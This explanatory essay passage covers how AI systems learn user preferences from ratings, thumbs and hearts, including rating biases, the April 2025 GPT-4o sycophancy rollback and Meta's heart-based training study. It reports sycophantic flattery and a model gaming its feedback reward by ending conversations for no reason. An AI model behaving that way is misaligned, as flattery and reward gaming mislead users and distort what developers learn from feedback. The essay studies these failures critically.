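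A system can treat a top rating as "at least this good", as with a difference slider dragged all the way to one end. This doesn't recover the order of two responses that both got the top rating, so the user would have to compare them directly. A slider that runs from "worse than usual" to "better than usual" would leave more room at the top, but what counts as usual would change as the system improves.

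That kind of change can also happen without a new label. According to range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in the 1960s, people judge an item partly by where it falls among the others they have seen. A user might rate a clear explanation 80 after seeing three poor ones, but 65 after seeing ten good ones. If the user's standards rise as the system improves during the session, the ratings may stay level and hide the improvement. Occasionally asking the user to rate an earlier response again would reveal the drift, but each repeat would use up a question.

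Biases that affect choices also affect sliders. *EmPO* (2024) had people rate a chatbot's empathy from 0 to 100, and longer replies still distorted the ratings despite attempts in the survey to prevent this. Giving each attribute its own slider doesn't necessarily make people judge the attributes separately. Hosking and colleagues included responses that answered a different question, and raters marked them down for relevance, but also for factual errors and contradictions, even though neither depends on the question. Similarly, a user who dislikes a response may lower its sliders for tone, clarity and accuracy together.

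### Learning only from what was shown

A system gets feedback only on the responses it shows, and it chooses those using its earlier estimates. Suppose the student prefers long answers by a reward gap of 1, which means they pick a brief one 27% of the time. If they do so on the first question and the system then shows only equally brief answers that differ in tone, no later choice can correct the mistake. The risk is greatest when a system always shows the two responses it currently rates highest. Choosing questions by information gain reduces the risk, because a question about length is still informative while the student's preference on length is uncertain.

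Occasionally asking about a random pair provides some protection. In the tutoring benchmark by Puech and colleagues, CODuel had about half the excess regret of random pairs with the eight written profiles. Making one question in ten random would therefore raise CODuel's excess regret by an estimated 9% if the extra information were never useful.

Random pairs help a single student only a little. Each pair includes two of the six teaching styles, so after two random pairs there is a 44% chance that a given style has not appeared. Across 350 students with 24 questions each, each style would appear in about 280 of about 840 random pairs, which is enough to notice that the system is neglecting a style many students like. The random pairs also provide a fairer test of the system's predictions, because the system's choice of questions doesn't affect which pairs are in the test. Most of the benefit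 therefore goes to later students, although the current student has to answer the random questions.

Random pairs can't correct for changes in the user. People often come to like things more with familiarity, and a student who sees nothing but worked examples may learn to prefer them, or get tired of them. Opinions can shift even faster. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), where discussions averaged 3.41 exchanges, people who talked to an AI designed to be objective had about five times the odds of losing confidence in their view, compared with people who talked to an ordinary one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 13.6, and the overall test across all versions of the AI was less conclusive (p = 0.056). People also rated the objective AI as less respectful than the strongly sycophantic one (3.66 compared with 4.47), so a system that learned only from such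 ratings would drop the version most likely to make people reconsider.

To test whether exposure changes preferences, a developer could randomly give similar users different styles for a few weeks and then offer them all the same choices. This means knowingly giving some people a worse experience. In tutoring, a developer can also check how much students learn, which doesn't depend on taste. Puech and colleagues point out that the style a student prefers may not be the one that helps them learn. They recommend combining choices with measures of learning, and letting students see and change the tutor's style.

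### Thumbs and hearts in deployed products

Companies can collect feedback from millions of users, which removes most of the random error but none of the bias. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 illustrates this problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began to restore the old version the next day.

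The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

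This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no comparison of versions with and without the thumbs reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect.

Before release, small trials with users gave good results, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the user trials. These measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, and a model that flatters people can do well on all three. A test that has the same bias as the training signal can't detect that bias, however many users take part.

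*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the hearts that people can add to its chatbot's responses. The company trained a model to predict which responses would get a heart, then tuned a Llama model on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. It randomly assigned users to versions that gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

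| Measure | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in automatic helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in length | – | +1% | −2% |

People gave more hearts after the training, but the 28% gain at the higher weight amounts to 280 more hearts per million responses, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The model also learned that people often add a heart when they say goodbye. It began to end conversations for no reason, and its responses contained about half as many follow-up questions.

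For the smaller gain, Han and colleagues report a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, but they treat every response as independent. They assigned versions to users, and someone who likes giving hearts may give several, so the true interval is probably wider and could include zero.

Length barely changed, because the researchers had made sure that the heart predictor didn't depend much on it. But the predictor penalised even appropriate refusals, since people rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering the data helped only a little, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. The predictor also distinguished poorly between true and false responses. Each known bias therefore needed its own correction, and the "bye" habit appeared because nobody had corrected for it in advance.

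A heart is also ambiguous in ways that more data can't resolve. The person may have liked the facts, the warmth, being agreed with, or the end of a pleasant conversation. A missing heart is even less informative, since people gave one to only about 0.1% of responses. Most of the other responses went to people who were satisfied, dissatisfied or unaware of the button, and the training data treated all these responses alike. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week, but enthusiastic people may do both.

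Hearts are also far too rare for learning one person's preferences. At the average rate, a user who receives 100 responses a week gives one heart every ten weeks. Both Meta and OpenAI used such feedback to change a shared model, so these cases show what happens when a bias that many users share enters training, but not whether a separate estimate for each user would be better or worse. Separate estimates could reduce flattery for users who dislike it, but for users who reward it, nobody else's feedback would limit the flattery.

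### Tone settings

A product can let users set the tone themselves instead of guessing it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. In 2025 it added preset personalities and, in December, settings for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Anthropic had introduced styles such as "Concise" and "Formal" for its Claude models in late 2024. These controls have only a few positions.

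Records of how people use the settings would be hard to interpret. Someone who leaves warmth at its default may like that level or may never have opened the menu. Someone who chooses more warmth may want friendlier wording, but if the model also becomes more agreeable, we can't tell from the record which change made them keep the setting. People who stay longer after changing the tone may have been the most interested users to begin with.

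Assigning defaults at random would separate some of these explanations. Suppose a company starts half of its new users on a warm tone and half on a neutral one. If users have stable preferences and know about the setting, the two groups should end up with about the same mix of tones. If most users in both groups keep the tone they started with, the default is determining the setting, and the company shouldn't treat the setting as evidence of what they want. Sending a reminder about the menu to a random half of each group would show how many users hadn't known they could change the tone.
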